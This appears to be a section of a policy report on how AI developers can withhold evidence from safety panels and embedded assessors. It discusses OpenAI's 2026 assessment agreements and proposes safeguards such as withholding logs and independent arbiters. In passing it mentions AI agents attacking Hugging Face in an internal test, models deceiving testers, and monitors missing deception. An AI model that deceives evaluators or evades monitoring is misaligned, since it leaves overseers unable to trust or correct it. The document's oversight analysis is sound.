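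### Evidence labelled as commercial

A developer might keep a document from a panel because it could bias the members or because it could help a rival if it leaked. A revenue forecast could bias members even if they never repeated it, which is a reason to limit what they read. A description of a new training method won't bias them, so the concern is confidentiality. That is mainly a reason to limit what members publish, because they can read a secret and keep it, as the FDA's advisers do. If a panel confuses the two reasons, a rule meant for sales figures may keep it from seeing the training record it needs.

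Blinding a safety panel to commercial forecasts makes it more likely that safety evidence will be withheld as commercial information. A product manager who doesn't want the panel to read an incident report can cite the blinding rule if the report names a large customer.

A claim of commercial confidentiality can turn out to be unfounded when somebody checks it. In 2007 two researchers in Denmark, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, asked the European Medicines Agency for the full trial reports on two slimming drugs. The agency refused, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who had the reports inspected and found nothing commercially confidential in them. In 2010 the agency agreed to release them. By then it had recommended suspending one of the drugs, rimonabant, because of its psychiatric side effects.

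Even a little selective withholding can make a clean file much less informative. Suppose, as before, that a safe model passes a set of tests 50% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time, so a safe model is ten times as likely to pass. Now suppose the developer removes a share *h* of all failures as confidential, and the panel can't tell that anything is missing. The chance that the file contains no failure becomes

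0.5 + 0.5*h* for a safe model, and 0.05 + 0.95*h* for a dangerous one.

If the developer removes one failure in five, a safe model has a 60% chance of producing a clean file and a dangerous one has a 24% chance. The safe model is then only 2.5 times as likely to produce a clean file, but members who don't know about the removals will still treat the file as if the ratio were ten.

### Advice softened in advance

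Scientific advisers sometimes drop a recommendation because they expect the people in charge to reject it. In 1988 the British government asked a small working party, chaired by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on BSE, or "mad cow disease". Southwood later said that the group had considered a ban on cattle brains in all human food but thought the agriculture ministry would never accept it. The ministry was responsible for farmers' livelihoods as well as food safety. Ministers did ban the riskiest offal from human food in 1989, and in 1996 the government acknowledged that the disease had probably spread to people.

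Southwood's group probably didn't need a forecast of lost beef sales to guess how the ministry would react. Members of an AI panel may likewise expect some advice to be unwelcome, even if they never see the developer's commercial forecasts.

Hiding commercial forecasts from a panel can even lead its members to soften their advice more, because they may overestimate what it would cost the developer. Suppose a panel would like two more weeks of testing but doesn't ask because it assumes the delay would ruin a major launch. If the engineers are waiting for new chips anyway, the delay would have cost almost nothing. If members record the conditions they want alongside their private estimates, an auditor can later compare those conditions with the final advice and see which were dropped.

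### What OpenAI's assessors can see

OpenAI has tried to settle many of these questions by contract. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, sets out its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro, OpenAI links the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length in the newsletter thezvi, calls all four organisations good choices.

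| Assessor | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data; test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor training and fix faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Internal models and systems |
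| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, with their raw written reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts |

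None of this is commercial information, though people who work in the building for months will probably overhear a good deal about launches. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's team will stay for six weeks from early December.

A developer can keep evidence from an assessor by agreeing to a narrow assignment, without labelling any document confidential. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour that would include internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about what it will cover. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

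Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has since complained that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the original terms already restricted access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. It is unclear whether OpenAI later narrowed the agreement or the two sides read a narrow agreement differently.

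Lack of time can have much the same effect. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. The team had so much material that it had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered much worse than human researchers'. A developer could truthfully say it had shown such a team a large archive, even though no person had read most of it.

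### Talking to staff and publishing the results

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An engineer worried about a faulty monitor must therefore accept that the company will know about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, argues that interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

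Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee has told it unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. If an approved engineer said that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in May, for example, Apollo would need either OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence, such as the monitor's own records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or an outsider's misunderstanding, but it also lets the company keep an accurate statement out of the report when no other record exists.

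OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not do either merely because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful but will be hard to enforce, because much unfavourable evidence is also confidential. A transcript in which a model deceives a tester may reveal both a serious fault and something about how OpenAI trains its models. To prove a breach, Apollo would have to show why OpenAI wanted the transcript removed. The exclusion rule for directors raises the same problem of motive.

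Apollo plans two reports, and may tell readers how redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights. Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release, so the public report may leave out the most worrying models. The SSC will receive the complete findings, and the public will have to rely on it to act on anything Transluce can't publish.

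OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, and security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix one before they publish it. But if the period runs past the launch, people will be using the model before they can read the warning. A safety panel could require the developer to fix the flaw or publish the finding before release.

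The protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before they move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Such moves do happen. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo. But a waiting period for individuals would not apply to a company that buys its assessor. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the prospect of a sale that large could influence an assessor far more than an annual fee. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends.

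### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics judge the November agreements against that pledge. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its view is especially credible because it signed one of the agreements and has no obvious reason to understate the access it obtained.

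OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. Her statement defends the access as sufficient for each task, which is not the standard Altman set. On the terms published so far, he has not kept his promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions, which should show whether the pilots were a first step.

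Anthropic appears to offer more in at least one respect, since METR's staff there have office space and internal tools. They have also had some freedom to report uncomfortable facts. Boise State Public Radio cites a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, which alarmed some people in the field, as an example of what outside evaluators can reveal. But office space and tools don't determine who approves redactions or whether an assessor may quote an engineer, and those terms would matter more in comparing what the two companies let the public learn.

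METR also tried a different way of publishing with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then one public report. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independently of any launch. An unwelcome finding is therefore less likely to threaten a particular release date, so authors and developers have less reason to soften it. However, the developers still had to approve any non-public facts before METR could disclose them.

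### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI explained publicly why it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni the week before. It said a thorough investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their open letter described. OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that reason, according to Financial Express. The company gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

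Korbak and colleagues give a different account in their letter. They write that OpenAI was still working out its policies for such cases when Korbak dealt with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and that he tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and they say he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

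The researchers claim the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to work with outside safety organisations in ways that used to be normal. If so, the embedded assessors may learn less from interviews, even with people on the approved list. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with such organisations and that it encourages internal criticism.

Research on other scientists suggests that a public controversy can have this effect. The sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed American health researchers whose federal grants had come under political attack in 2003. About half of the 82 who replied said they now left controversial words out of their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped some topics. The respondents had all been targets themselves, so the survey can't show how their colleagues reacted. A similar independent survey of OpenAI's staff could test the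 researchers' claim.

Clearer rules would help whichever account is right. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns includes an anonymous hotline but forbids revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. An engineer who explains to an assessor why a monitor missed a deception may have to raise a concern and reveal a trade secret at once. The company could give staff a short list of subjects they may not discuss with assessors and let anyone talk about the rest. That would be easier to follow than a list of approved people, and employees would not draw attention to themselves by asking to be added.

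### Reviewing a safety case from outside

Reviewers who work only from published documents don't need a developer's permission to publish, but they may lack basic facts. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining a safety case published by Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company clarified the case's main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with it.

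Reviewers who examined a Google DeepMind safety case could not establish whether the company had used it when deciding to deploy the model. The document didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident that caused losses above $1 billion. It also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A panel reviewing a public launch without an exposure forecast would likewise not know how many people the model might reach.

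The reviewers recommend that developers state which decision the safety case supports, describe the system and where it will operate, supply the hazard analysis, and explain how long the argument remains valid. A panel could use these items as a checklist and treat any that are missing as withheld. The reviewers could do their work only because Google DeepMind published its argument, which they praise. A developer that published nothing would have avoided their criticism, so a panel should not count a lack of outside objections in a developer's favour.

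### Logs, requests, arbiters and dissents

American courts have long required government agencies that refuse a freedom-of-information request to list the documents they are withholding and give a reason for each. A developer should likewise expand the gatekeeper's register to cover everything it withholds from a panel or an assessor, including trade secrets and security details. An entry might read "results of a cyber safeguard test, 12 May, 40 pages, withheld for security, summary available", and would also name the person who made the decision.

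With the log, panel members could distinguish a pass from a result that the developer had removed. In the example of the safe and dangerous models, a pass would again be ten times as likely to come from a safe model. If the developer withheld only failures, a withheld result would suggest that the model was dangerous, since dangerous models fail 95% of the time and safe ones 50%. The developer could still leave a failed test out of the log. To make that harder, it should enter each test before running it, as leading medical journals have required researchers to do with clinical trials since 2005.

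Members and assessors also need the right to request what is on the log. Transluce can already request more access during its pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety panel could go further by requiring a written answer within five working days. If the developer refuses to share a test result, members should make their estimate as though the result were bad, which would give a developer with a good result a reason to share it. This rule should not apply to commercial forecasts that the panel has agreed not to see.

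Somebody outside the developer should settle disputes about redactions. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the SSC, but the executives have an interest in the outcome, and the committee's members all attend the business's board meetings. A retired judge with a technical adviser would be more independent, if both sides agreed on the judge before any dispute arose. The arbiter should read the disputed passage, as the Ombudsman's staff did with the drug trials, and ask what specific harm publishing it would cause. If an assessor wrote that a safeguard failed in 14 of 200 attempts and described the method of attack, the arbiter could remove the method and keep the failure rate. The drug researchers waited three years for a result, so the arbiter would need a deadline of perhaps two weeks, and the assessor should be free to publish the undisputed parts in the meantime.

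Panels should also publish disagreement among their members. If four members put the risk of an accident at 1% and the fifth puts it at 5%, a panel that reports only the median will give 1% and leave out the fifth member's warning. The report should list all five estimates, without names if members prefer, and include any dissenting statement. The US National Transportation Safety Board already publishes its members' dissents with its reports. If the verdict could move a share price, the panel should release the dissent at the same time.

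Dissenting members need protection from dismissal as well. In 2009 the British home secretary dismissed David Nutt, the chair of the government's advisory council on drugs, after he publicly criticised the government's cannabis policy. Several other members resigned, and the following year the government adopted principles that recognised its advisers' academic freedom. A developer could give panel members fixed terms and agree not to remove them for publishing a dissent that respects confidentiality. If the developer wants to redact part of a dissent, the outside arbiter should decide, because readers can easily discount a dissent when its evidence has been removed.
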